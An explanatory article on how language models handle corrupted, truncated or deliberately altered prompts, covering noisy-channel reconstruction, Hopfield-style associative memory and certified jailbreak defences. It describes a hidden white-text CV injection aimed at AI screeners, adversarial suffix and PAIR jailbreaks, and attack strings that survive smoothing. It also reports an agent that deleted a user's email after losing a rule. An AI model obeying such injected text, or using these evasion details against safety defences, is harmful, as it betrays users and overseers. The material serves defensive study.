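# Recovering intended AI behaviour from corrupted, partial or degraded prompts

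## Damaged prompts and what recovery means

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to have it do a task, such as answering a question, summarising a contract or deleting files. The text the model receives often differs slightly from what its author intended. People mistype, scanners misread letters, dictation software mishears words, and some systems cut long conversations to a summary. Some people also alter text on purpose to change what a model does. A clean prompt is the text its author meant the model to receive, and a damaged prompt is the altered text it receives instead. Researchers studying recovery ask when a model given only the damaged prompt still does what the user and the system's developer intended.

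Language models often cope surprisingly well with damaged prompts. But Garg and Beck (2026) point out in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* that when models do fail, the output may give no sign that anything went wrong. Whoever runs the system then needs another way to identify risky inputs before acting on the answer.

### From text to behaviour

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a model answers a typed question. Software first joins the question to any earlier conversation and to the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes everything the user types and sets the model's role and tone. It then splits this text into tokens and replaces each one with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 or 1,024, for example) that represents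 the token's meaning. A trained neural network uses these lists to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker.

Damage to a prompt has an effect as early as when the text is split into tokens. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that a single extra space can produce a significantly different sequence of tokens. A slip that a human reader would hardly notice may therefore give the network quite different numerical input.

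The network is usually a transformer, a stack of layers that can number from 12 to 96 or more. Each token position has its own vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer reads from that vector and adds its output back into it. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Within a layer, the feedforward network processes each position separately, while attention moves information between positions by taking a weighted sum over the current position and those before it. In the textbook's chapter on transformers, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where the vector for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road".

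Attention also lets intact words compensate for a misspelled one. In these models, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, so the vector at a misspelled word cannot reflect the rest of the sentence, but later positions can combine the misspelled word with its neighbours.

Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Jurafsky and Martin divide the process into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. It gains a great deal of knowledge this way but does not learn to follow instructions. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model replied with a similar request about gravity. Instruction tuning teaches the model to follow instructions, using tens or hundreds of thousands of examples paired with suitable responses.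 Preference alignment then uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred kind more probable. The last stage rewards answers that software can check, for instance in mathematics.

Models learn to refuse mainly during instruction tuning and preference alignment. In one of the textbook's instruction examples, a user asks how to obtain someone's social security number, and the model learns to decline. In one of its preference pairs, a parent asks the model to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone, and the preferred response is a refusal.

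Unlike training, a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the model picks up from it is gone when the conversation ends. Damage to a prompt therefore doesn't remove a trained tendency to refuse, although a garbled request may no longer trigger it. But a rule that exists only as text in the conversation, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm", is lost if that text is lost. A loss of this sort reportedly preceded one agent's deletion of a user's email.

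The same division limits what any model can restore. If a smudge hides the last word of "The capital of France is Paris", the weights can supply it. If the smudge hides a customer's account number, they cannot, and the number is recoverable only if it appears somewhere else in the text. (An associative memory, a system that returns a stored pattern when given a noisy or partial version of it, is a classic mathematical model of recall from weights.)

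### Three kinds of damage

**Noise** is accidental error scattered through a text, such as typos, scanning and speech-recognition mistakes, and the occasional dropped word. Someone dictates "book a table for two at eight" and the assistant receives "book a table for too at ate". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their appendix on spelling correction, cite estimates of spelling error rates ranging from 1–2% when people carefully retype printed text to 10–15% in web queries. Between 25% and 40% of spelling errors produce a valid English word, as in "leaving in about fifteen minuets". Checking each word against a dictionary catches "graffe" but not "minuets", so any word in the text might be an error of this type. *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (2014) therefore treats finding these errors as the main difficulty.

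**Omission** removes whole stretches of text through truncation, redaction or summarising. For example, an employee might paste only the last message of a long email thread into an assistant and ask for a reply, leaving out a condition the client set in the first message. The remaining text may read fluently and show no sign that anything is missing.

**Deliberate damage** is text that someone adds or alters to change the model's behaviour. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV telling any AI screening tool to rate the candidate highly. Hiding commands in material that a model will process is called prompt injection. People also disguise harmful requests, such as by using odd spelling, to try to get them past refusal training.

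Deliberate damage calls for a different standard of evidence than random noise, for which it makes sense to measure how often a model fails on average. Against an adversary, Chen and colleagues ask whether any input within the permitted changes produces the bad outcome. A model could withstand a million random typos and still fail that test, because the adversary can search for alterations and needs only one that works.

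The boundaries between these categories are rough, since a typist who skips a "not" and a summariser that leaves it out produce the same damaged prompt. Sorting damage by cause is still useful because the cause determines how likely a given loss was, and any sensible guess about the original depends on that likelihood.

### What counts as recovery

Recovery means that a model f, given a damaged version c(x) of a clean prompt x, still produces the intended response y, so that f(c(x)) = y. Garg and Beck use this scheme but confine it to label-preserving damage, which leaves the correct answer unchanged and still determinable. For instance, when they delete or scramble words in a reading-comprehension passage, they protect the words that contain the answer. Without this restriction, nobody could score the results fairly, since a model can't be expected to produce information that no longer exists.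 But good scores on these tests are therefore little evidence of how a model handles prompts whose crucial words are missing.

For a deployed assistant, y has to be the intended behaviour as a whole, which is what the model would do on the clean prompt if it followed both the user's legitimate request and the rules set by the developer and the operator (the business that runs the service). The model's real response to the clean prompt may differ from this. One of Garg and Beck's measures checks whether the clean and damaged prompts lead to the same output tokens. This is a reasonable test of stability, but a model that gave the same harmful answer to both would pass it. They also caution that matching outputs alone do not show that the model carried out the same computation. On a multiple-choice question, the outputs may match by chance.

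Whether a model recovers the meaning of a request is separate from whether it responds safely, so there are four possible outcomes to distinguish. Suppose a user types "how do i get somones socal secruity numbr", meaning someone else's number.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Recovered and safe | The model identifies the request and declines. (With an ordinary misspelled question, it identifies the question and answers it.) |
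| Recovered and unsafe | The model identifies the request and explains how to get the number. |
| Not recovered but harmless | The model replies that it cannot make out the message, or explains how to replace one's own lost card. |
| Wrongly recovered and acted on | The model settles on something the user did not mean and does it. An agent that receives "do not delete the drafts" without its first two words, and deletes them, is the plainest case. |

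Only "recovered and safe" is recovery in the full sense; in the "recovered and unsafe" case, the model has recovered only the meaning. Many tests blur these distinctions. A safety test that counts harmful answers gives the same score to a model that understood a garbled request and declined it as to a model that couldn't understand it. The second model might well become more dangerous as it gets better at reading damaged prompts. A test that counts correct answers marks a harmless "please rephrase" and a mistaken deletion as equally wrong. That matters most for agents, models that can act by calling other programs, because their mistakes can have effects beyond the text they produce.

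### Reconstruction as Bayes' rule

How should one guess the original from a damaged copy? The standard answer is the noisy channel model, which *Tackling Sequence to Sequence Mapping Problems with Neural Networks* (2018) traces to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. It combines knowledge of which messages are likely with knowledge of how the channel corrupts them. For a damaged text d and a candidate original x, Bayes' rule gives:

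P(x | d) ∝ P(x) × P(d | x)

P(x) is the prior, the probability that someone would write x. P(d | x) is the channel model, the probability that x would turn into d. The full rule also divides by P(d), which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect their ranking. The channel can be a scanner, a speech recogniser or a careless typist. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* observes that the mathematics is identical in such cases.

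Spelling correction was an early use. In *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, Church and Gale (1991) assume that typists know which words they want and that noise is added on the way to the keyboard. For each word the Unix spelling checker rejected, their program ranked the possible corrections by probability. Jurafsky and Martin work through the typo "acress" using error counts from *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990). "Across" is about 13 times as common as "actress", but typing "acress" for "actress" (a dropped t) is about 13 times as probable as typing it for "across" (an e for an o). The two factors almost cancel, and "across" scores slightly higher, at 2.8 to 2.7.

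That answer is wrong. The writer had described someone as a "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour..." Once the prior takes account of the words on either side, "actress" leads by roughly two thousand to one. The first calculation had ignored this context, although the surviving text contained it. Context can also mislead, because a corrector that works through a damaged text has to rely on its own earlier guesses. *Estimating Post-OCR Denoising Complexity on Numerical Texts* (2023) notes that one wrong guess can distort the prior for the next word.

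When a text contains only valid words, the calculation must include the possibility that the text is already correct. Spelling correctors do this by setting a probability, perhaps 0.95 or 0.99, that a word is the one its author intended. Even then, simple versions tend to overcorrect, replacing rare but correct words, such as names, with more common ones. More careful systems make a change only when the correction scores higher than the original by a set margin.

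An instruction can pose the same problem with more at stake. In an example with invented numbers, a user's assistant receives the message "Delete the drafts". Based on what the user has been doing, the prior probability is 0.7 that they meant this and 0.3 that they meant "Do not delete the drafts". The connection delivers a message like the first intact with probability 0.9, and loses the first words of a message like the second with probability 0.1.

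| What the user meant | Prior | Chance of arriving as "Delete the drafts" | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the drafts | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 95.5% |
| Do not delete the drafts | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 4.5% |

The products add up to 0.66, so the chance that the user wanted to keep the drafts is 0.03/0.66, or about 4.5%. The literal reading is about twenty times more likely. Suppose that a wrong deletion carries a loss of 100 and asking the user a question carries a loss of 1. Deleting at once has an expected loss of about 4.5, so the assistant should ask. With these losses, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a wrong deletion exceeds 1%. If the drafts were easy to restore and a wrong deletion carried a loss of only 10, the expected loss would fall below 0.5 and the assistant should go ahead. The right action therefore depends on how harmful a mistake would be,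 as well as on which reading is most probable. Current models seem unlikely to ask in such cases. Jurafsky and Martin cite research that they avoid asking clarification questions and make incorrect assumptions about what users want.

The weak point of the calculation is the 0.1. "Delete the drafts" is a complete sentence, and nothing in it suggests that two words are missing, so the figure has to come from knowledge of the channel. A voice interface that often clips the start of a recording might justify it. For a typed message, one in a thousand may be more accurate, and then the assistant should delete the drafts. A model with no information about how its prompt reached it cannot tell these situations apart. Deliberate damage is a harder problem, because an adversary who knows how the system guesses can choose alterations that exploit those guesses, and past error rates are then a poor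 guide to what will arrive.

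## How associative memory models complete a damaged pattern

Bayes' rule ranks the candidate originals but doesn't specify how a system could store many of them and find the best one without checking each in turn. Associative memories are one way to do this. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gave the example of a stored journal reference, "H. A. Kramers & G. H. Wannier Phys. Rev. 60, 252 (1941)". The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the whole entry, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even from the misspelled "Vannier, (1941)".

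### Hopfield's network

The network has N units, each of which is either on or off. Hopfield wrote these states as 1 and 0, but most later work uses +1 and −1, which makes the formulas simpler. A pattern p is a list of N such values, like the black and white pixels of a small image. To store a set of patterns, the designer gives each pair of units i and j the weight

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σ pᵢpⱼ

where the sum runs over all the stored patterns. Two units that usually agree in those patterns get a positive weight, and two that usually differ get a negative one. No unit has a connection to itself. The weights are symmetric, meaning that unit i influences unit j exactly as strongly as j influences i.

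Recall begins with the units set to the damaged pattern, called the cue. The units then update one at a time, in random order. Each adds up its input from all the others,

hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼsⱼ

where sⱼ is the current value of unit j. The unit takes the value +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative, and stays as it is if the total is zero.

Suppose a network of five units stores only the pattern (1, 1, −1, 1, −1), and the cue is (1, 1, −1, 1, 1), with the last entry wrong. Each of the four correct units contributes −0.2 to the last unit's input. The total is −0.8, so the last unit switches to −1 and the pattern is complete. The other four units receive inputs with the same sign as their current values, so they don't change, whichever unit updates first.

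To show that such a network always settles, Hopfield defined a quantity called the energy:

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

The sum runs over all i and j with i ≠ j, and the ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. Energy is low when units with a positive weight between them agree and units with a negative weight differ. When unit i flips, only the terms that contain sᵢ change. Because the weights are symmetric, those terms add up to −sᵢhᵢ before the flip and +sᵢhᵢ after it, so the energy changes by 2sᵢhᵢ. A unit flips only if its value and its input have opposite signs, which makes this change negative. In the five-unit example, the energy falls from −0.4 to −2. Since the network has only 2ᴺ states, its energy can't keep falling forever, and it stops at a state where no single flip would lower the energy.

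Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, stresses that this proof depends heavily on its conditions. If all the units update simultaneously, the network can alternate between two states indefinitely. Networks with asymmetric weights generally have no such energy function, although Hopfield's simulated networks of 30 units with random asymmetric weights still usually settled into a stable state. Most importantly for recovery, the proof doesn't guarantee that the state the network settles into is the right memory.

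### Basins and spurious states

An attractor is a state that the network's updates return to from nearby states, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it. The network can recover a damaged pattern if that pattern still lies in the original's basin.

Hopfield estimated the size of these basins by storing five random memories in a network of 30 units and altering them at random. When the cue differed from the nearest memory in five units or fewer, the network reached that memory more than 90% of the time. Beyond that, the success rate fell smoothly, to 20% at a distance of 12 units. When he started the network from entirely random states, about 85% of runs ended in stored memories or their mirror images, which have every unit reversed and are also stable under this storage rule. Another 5% ended very close to a stored memory, and 10% ended in stable states "of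 no obvious meaning".

Some attractors, called spurious states, correspond to no stored pattern. The overlap m between the current state and a memory is the share of units that agree minus the share that disagree. Apart from a constant, the energy is −(N/2) Σ m², summed over the memories. Spurious states arise because a state can lower its energy by matching either one memory perfectly or several moderately well. For example, a state can blend three random memories by setting each unit to the value that at least two of them share. In a large network, this blend agrees with each memory on about three-quarters of the units. Its energy is about −3N/8, which is higher than the −N/2 of a true memory, but the blend can still be stable. If a cue falls into its basin, the network settles into the blend instead of recovering a stored memory.

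Memories that are too similar can also merge. Hopfield stored eight memories in a network of 100 units and varied how many units two of them differed in. When they differed in 30 units, both were usually stable. At 20 units they were usually distinct but displaced from the stored patterns, and at 10 they often fused. The network is therefore worst at separating memories so similar that a little damage could turn one into the other.

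Hopfield also described a way for the network's output to show that a cue is unfamiliar. Adding the same threshold to every unit makes the all-off state a likely stopping point, and the network settles there when a cue doesn't resemble any memory closely enough. That outcome is the counterpart of a "not recovered but harmless" reply.

Whether a blend counts as an error depends on the task. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. With few training images, the models mostly reproduced them. As the training set outgrew what the models could memorise, spurious patterns appeared, and with still more data the models mainly produced new images. Blending is a fault in a system that should return a stored reference, but handling new material requires outputs that aren't stored.

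### How many patterns fit

Every stored pattern contributes to the same weights, so a unit's input combines a signal from the right memory with interference from the others. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five random memories were almost always stable. With 15 memories, about half settled into states with fewer than five errors, while the rest ended up in quite different states. Hopfield concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N memories before recall errors become severe.

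Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky later calculated the more precise figure of 0.138N, often rounded to 0.14N. According to Dehghani, the patterns must be random and independent, with +1 and −1 equally likely, the weights must follow the rule above, and the updates must involve no random errors. The figure is also a limit for very large networks, and it allows a small fraction of wrong units in the recalled pattern. Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, add that the original calculation was not rigorous, and that later proofs confirmed a capacity proportional to N but with smaller constants.

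If every unit must be right, the limit falls to N/(2 ln N) for any one chosen pattern to be stable, and to N/(4 ln N) for all of them to be stable together. For 1,000 units, the three formulas give about 138, 72 and 36 patterns. Other storage rules can approach N patterns, so the 0.14 figure does not apply to all associative memories.

Recall breaks down sharply at the limit because each wrong unit distorts the input to the others, which causes more errors. Without this feedback, if crosstalk were simple random noise, only about 0.4% of units would be unstable at a load of 0.138N. Well below the limit, the network can repair a lot of damage. In one of Dehghani's simulations, with 18 patterns in 400 units, it fully restored a memory after 28% of its units had flipped.

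### Steeper energy functions

Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, attribute the low capacity to an energy that falls too slowly as the state approaches a memory, which lets many weak resemblances compete with one strong one. They replace the square in the energy with a steeper function F:

E = −Σ F(p · s)

Here p · s is the number of units on which memory p and the current state agree, minus the number on which they disagree. F(x) = x² gives the classical network, and steeper functions, such as x³ or x⁴, give networks called dense associative memories.

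Suppose a cue scores 60 with the right memory and 10 with each of many others. If F(x) = x², the right memory contributes 36 times as much to the energy as any one competitor, so a few dozen competitors together can match it. The ratio rises to 1,296 if F(x) = x⁴ and to about 5 × 10²¹ if F(x) = eˣ.

Krotov and Hopfield illustrate the gain with a network of three units, x, y and z. It stores the four patterns in which z is +1 if x and y differ and −1 if they are the same. Given x and y, the network should fill in z. The classical rule fails because z depends on x and y in combination, which pairwise weights cannot represent. Each pair of units agrees in two of the patterns and differs in the other two, so every weight is zero. The network succeeds when the energy uses the cube of each stored pattern's overlap with the current state. For x = 1 and y = −1, the energy is −24 if z = 1 and +24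 if z = −1, so the network picks z = 1, which has the lower energy.

The capacity of a dense memory grows as Nⁿ⁻¹ when F(x) = xⁿ. For 1,000 units, Krotov and Hopfield's formula for error-free recall gives a capacity of about 72 random patterns with squares and about 24,000 with cubes. Dehghani points out that this extra capacity requires more parameters, because storing each pattern explicitly makes the number of parameters grow with the number of patterns. Demircigil and colleagues used F(x) = eˣ and proved that the number of memories can then grow exponentially with N.

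### The softmax update and attention

These networks use on/off units, whereas the layers of a language model work with vectors of real numbers. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, extended the exponential memory to such vectors. If the stored patterns are the columns of a matrix X and the current state is q, the next state is

q′ = X softmax(βXᵀq)

The update takes the dot product of q with each stored pattern as a similarity score. It then applies the softmax function, which multiplies each score by β, raises e to the result and divides by the sum of these exponentials. This gives the patterns positive weights that add up to 1, and the new state is the average of the patterns under these weights. Raising β shifts weight from the other patterns to the best match, until the best match has nearly all of it.

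This update also has an energy function, E = ½‖q‖² − (1/β) ln Σ exp(βp · q), up to a constant. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring the energy to a limit, at a minimum or a saddle point (a balance point from which the energy falls in some directions). When a pattern is well separated from the others, a single update from a nearby cue usually lands very close to it, with an error that shrinks exponentially as the separation grows. When several patterns resemble each other, the state can settle near their average, and when no pattern stands out, it settles near the average of all the patterns. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) notes that softmax also prevents exact convergence to a stored pattern. Variants that can give some patterns a weight of exactly zero avoid this.

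The formula resembles attention in a transformer. Attention compares a query q with a set of key vectors to get weights, then uses those weights to average a set of value vectors. If the keys and values are the rows of matrices K and V, the output is softmax(qKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the number of entries in each key. When the keys and values are both the stored patterns and β = 1/√d, one step of attention is exactly one softmax update.

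The algebraic match between transformers and associative memories is exact but narrow. Dehghani notes that transformers generally learn separate keys and values, perform many other operations, and pass the result through different layers instead of repeating one update until it settles. The algebra alone therefore can't establish whether language models as a whole behave like associative memories. The stored patterns in this comparison also come from the model's input text, so a damaged prompt can corrupt the memory as well as the cue.

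### Two memories and two damaged cues

A small example shows which kinds of damage the softmax update can repair. Suppose the stored patterns are a = (1, 1, 1, 1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1), β = 1, and 0 marks a missing entry.

The cue (1, 1, 1, 0) has lost its fourth entry. Its dot product with a is 3 and with b is 1, so a gets a weight of e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88.

| Update | Weight on a | Weight on b | New state |
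|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | (1, 0.76, 1, 0.76) |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | (1, 0.91, 1, 0.91) |
| After settling | 0.98 | 0.02 | (1, 0.96, 1, 0.96) |

The surviving second entry points to a, and the memory fills in the missing fourth entry. The state ends near a but not exactly on it, because b still has a small weight.

The cue (1, 0, 1, 0) has lost one more entry, and its two missing entries are the only ones that distinguish a from b. Both dot products are 2, so both weights are 0.5. The update returns the average of a and b, which is (1, 0, 1, 0) again, so repeating it doesn't change the cue.

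This balance is unstable. If the second entry is 0.01 instead of 0, the first update gives a weight of 0.505 to a. While the imbalance is small, each further update roughly doubles it, and after ten updates a has a weight of about 0.98. Starting from −0.01 leads to b in the same way. In both cases the final state is as clear-cut as the one reached from the good cue, so nothing in it shows that a stray value decided the outcome. Hopfield observed something similar in his original network, where an ambiguous cue led at random to one of the memories it most resembled.

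Lowering the sharpness, β, removes this false confidence, but it also prevents recall. With β at 0.5 or below, every cue in this example eventually drifts to the average of the stored patterns, (1, 0, 1, 0), even if the cue clearly favours a.

If a and b are equally likely beforehand and the channel adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1/β to every entry, then by Bayes' rule the weights in the first update are exactly the probabilities that the cue came from a or from b. Later updates treat the network's own output as new evidence, so the final 0.98 is not a better estimate than the initial 0.88.

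A different channel would need different weights. If the channel erases entries but never alters them, the cue (1, 1, 1, 0) can't have come from b, whose second entry is −1, so the probability of a is 1. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) generalise this point in *Adaptive Hopfield Network*. They define correct retrieval as returning the stored pattern most likely to have produced the cue, whereas most analyses count recall as successful if the output is close to any stored pattern, even if it is the wrong one. They also train the similarity measure on examples of how cues arise. That should help when damage is systematic, but no similarity measure can favour either memory given the cue (1, 0, 1, 0) if both were equally likely to produce it.

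### More memories, smaller basins

A network can correct errors in a memory only if the states around that memory lead back to it, and those states are then unavailable to other memories. Chaudhuri and Fiete (2017) describe this in *Associative content-addressable networks with exponentially many robust stable states* as a general trade-off between capacity and robustness to noise, because recovering from noise requires redundancy.

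Demircigil and colleagues' theorem gives the trade-off an explicit form for the exponential memory. Let the number of random memories be about e^(αN), and let ρ be the share of entries that are wrong in the cue. As N grows, the probability that one round of updates repairs every entry approaches 1, provided that

α < I(1 − 2ρ)/2, where I(x) = ½[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

Applied to 100 units, the formula gives the following figures. They are only indicative, since the theorem concerns the limit of large networks.

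| Share of entries wrong | Memories the formula allows |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 10¹⁵ |
| 10% | about 100 million |
| 25% | about 700 |
| 40% | about 3 |

This helps reconcile two descriptions of the same model. Demircigil and colleagues emphasise that its basins are almost as large as those of the classical network, which holds for moderate loads. Ramsauer and colleagues write that its radius of attraction vanishes, which holds at the maximum load, shown in the top row of the table.

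The softmax memory behaves similarly. In *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, Lucibello and Mézard (2023) find that when patterns are spread evenly on a sphere, raising the sharpness lets the model store ever more memories but makes their basins very small. Far below capacity, the basins are very large. For 1,000 memories in 1,000 dimensions, their approximation implies that the model can recover a memory from a random starting vector about 83 degrees away, which is almost a right angle.

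Chaudhuri and Fiete show that a network can combine exponentially many memories with large basins if the designer chooses suitable memories. They use the states that satisfy a large set of constraints, as in an error-correcting code, so the network can't store an arbitrary list of patterns. They also show that keeping the memories far apart doesn't guarantee recovery. In the Hamming code, the 16 valid seven-bit strings all differ from one another in at least three places, so a string with one wrong bit is always closest to the original. But when they built a network with these strings as its energy minima, the update rule could still turn a string with one error into the wrong valid string, because flipping a second, correct bit also lowered the energy.

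Random damage is also easier to handle than damage chosen by an adversary. Demircigil and colleagues' theorem assumes that the wrong entries are random, and Lucibello and Mézard note that adverse starting points would need a finer analysis. Chaudhuri and Fiete describe a high-capacity network whose units form tightly connected groups. Flipping most of the units in one group causes an error the network cannot correct, even though those units are a vanishingly small share of a large network.

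## What can be proved about recovery

Most theorems on associative memory cover only random damage, but a guarantee against an adversary has to cover every alteration within some limit. Researchers have obtained such guarantees for prompts by deliberately adding random damage.

### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing means judging many randomly altered copies of an input and combining the results. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) used it to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help it would normally refuse. They designed the method mainly for attacks that append a string of odd-looking characters to a harmful request. An automated search finds such a string by trying a very large number of candidates, and changing a small share of the string's characters usually stops the attack from working.

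SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a separate judge labels each answer as harmful or not. The system then returns one of the answers whose label matches the majority.

Suppose there are five copies and the model refuses each one with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The majority refuses if at least three copies do, which has probability

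10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

If the model refuses each copy with probability 0.4, the same sum gives 0.32, which is worse than using a single copy. Adding copies widens the gap between the two cases, and with eleven the figures become 0.99 and 0.25. Voting therefore helps only when the model already refuses most of the altered copies.

The defence works against brittle attacks. Without it, the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that receive harmful help) was 98% for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2, two open models of the time. The rate fell below 1% for both when Robey and colleagues used more than six copies of each prompt and replaced random characters in each copy.

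The method also damages every ordinary prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters altered in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. When more characters were altered, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. That reply is harmless, but some automatic judges count it as a successful attack.

### What the vote's guarantee assumes

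Robey and colleagues also derived a formula for the probability that the vote defeats an attack. It assumes that each attack string has a threshold k, and that the attack fails if k or more of the string's characters change and succeeds otherwise. The probability that a random copy changes at least k characters of the string can then be calculated by counting the possible changes, and the voting formula converts it into the probability that the vote defeats the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the result under the same assumption.

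A defender can't check this assumption for a string they have never seen, and measurements contradict its strict form. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) attacked 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and measured how often the attacks still succeeded after k characters were changed. The success rate fell roughly exponentially with k, then levelled off above zero. For one attack on Llama 2, the fitted curve is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which never drops below 1.3%.

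They therefore allow for a small probability ε that the attack survives k or more changes. For Llama 2, the curve supports k = 6 and ε = 0.05. If a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters at random, about 98% of copies will have six or more changes in the string. A single copy therefore defeats the attack with a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.98, or 93%. By the voting formula, five copies raise this to 99.7%.

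That last step is open to doubt because the 5% is an average over many attack strings, while the voting formula needs the survival rate of the particular string in the prompt. If 5% of strings survived nearly every alteration and the rest survived none, the average would still be about 5%, but the vote would fail against that 5% however many copies it used. An adversary would look for those strings. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's guarantee also assumes an attacker who does not adapt to the defence.

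Attacks that work through meaning are harder to disrupt. In one such attack, PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording a harmful request until the target complies. Kumarappan and Mehrotra found that as more characters were changed, PAIR's success rate fell more slowly and levelled off higher. In Robey and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4. A few wrong letters leave a persuasive argument intact, and a model that reads typos well will still follow it, so making models better at recovering meaning may weaken this defence.

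### Certification as a knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues do without a breaking point and certify one prompt at a time. They begin with a detector f, a language model with instructions to judge whether a prompt is harmful. Its output runs from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The smoothed detector is the average output over random alterations of the prompt:

g(x) = E[f(z)]

Here z is a randomly altered copy of x, and E is the average over all such copies. The system flags a prompt as harmful when g(x) is at least a threshold τ. For a harmful prompt, the certified radius is the largest number of token changes that provably cannot change the decision, whichever tokens the adversary picks and whatever replaces them.

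Averaging makes such a proof possible because similar prompts share some of their altered copies. Suppose an attacked prompt x′ differs from x in one token. If the random alteration overwrites that token, both prompts can produce the same copy, which the detector scores identically. This overlap limits how far g(x′) can fall below g(x).

Chen and colleagues find the limit using only one fact about the detector, its average p = g(x) on the original prompt. They estimate p by running the detector on a million altered copies and taking a cautious lower bound. Many possible detectors have the same average, so the proof has to hold for the worst one, which has the lowest g(x′).

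Finding that detector is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing items with different weights and values to fill a bag. Each possible copy z is an item. Its weight is the probability that x turns into z, and its value is the probability that x′ turns into z. An item goes in the bag if the imagined detector calls that copy harmful. The items in the bag must weigh p in total, because p is the detector's average on x. Their total value is g(x′), which the worst detector makes as small as possible.

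The solution takes items in increasing order of their ratio of value to weight until the total weight reaches p, using a fraction of the last item if necessary. The total value is a lower bound on g(x′). If this bound is at least τ, the decision is safe against that many token changes, and the next calculation allows one more change. With the random alterations that Chen and colleagues use, the bound depends only on how many tokens differ, so they don't need to search through the possible attacks.

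The simplest alteration blanks out each token with probability β. If x and x′ differ in d tokens, all d are blanked with probability βᵈ, and the copy is then equally likely to have come from either prompt. Every other copy of x still shows a token that x′ lacks, so x′ could not have produced it. The worst detector catches these copies first, because catching them does not help it catch copies of x′. They have total probability 1 − βᵈ, so a detector that catches copies of x with probability p must catch copies of x′ with probability at least p − (1 − βᵈ). For β = 0.1 and p = 0.995, the lower bounds are as follows.

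| Tokens changed | Chance that all of them come out blank | Floor for g(x′) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0 (no guarantee) |

Floors this low are useful only if the threshold is even lower. Chen and colleagues set τ at 0.000046, so the system flags a prompt if about one in 22,000 of its altered copies looks harmful. When they raised τ to 0.1 in a subset of configurations, the average radius fell to zero. This follows from the formula for the blanking method, because with β = 0.1 even a perfect detector has a floor of at most 0.1 after one change. The low threshold also raises the risk of false alarms. Chen and colleagues chose it using harmless prompts, but they note that this doesn't independently estimate how often the system would flag legitimate users.

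### How large the certified radii are

On 50 harmful requests from a standard test set, the average certified radius was 2.02 token changes for a GPT-4o detector, 1.54 for Llama-3-8B and 1.02 for Vicuna. The random alteration in these tests replaced tokens with other tokens instead of blanks.

A larger figure, 6.41 for the Llama-3-8B detector, comes from a more restricted setting. Chen and colleagues keep the first ten tokens of the request fixed, so the defence never alters them, add padding to the end of the prompt, and count only the adversary's substitutions after the fixed part. They also raise β to 0.25. In this setting, a larger radius isn't always an improvement. With the blanking method, the radius is 6.57 at β = 0.25, 12.35 at β = 0.5 and infinite at β = 1. It is infinite at β = 1 because the defence erases everything after the first ten tokens, whether an adversary or a legitimate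 user wrote it.

A radius larger than two tokens would not always be desirable. Changing one word can turn a request for instructions on building a bomb into one about building a shed, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens would have to lose their content before each request stopped being harmful. Their estimates put the ceiling on a sensible radius at 2.12 on average, so the certified radius of 2.02 is close to it. For longer prompts, the method falls well short of the ceiling. When they repeated each request five times, the estimated ceiling rose to 14.6, but the best certified radius for Llama-3-8B was 6.84.

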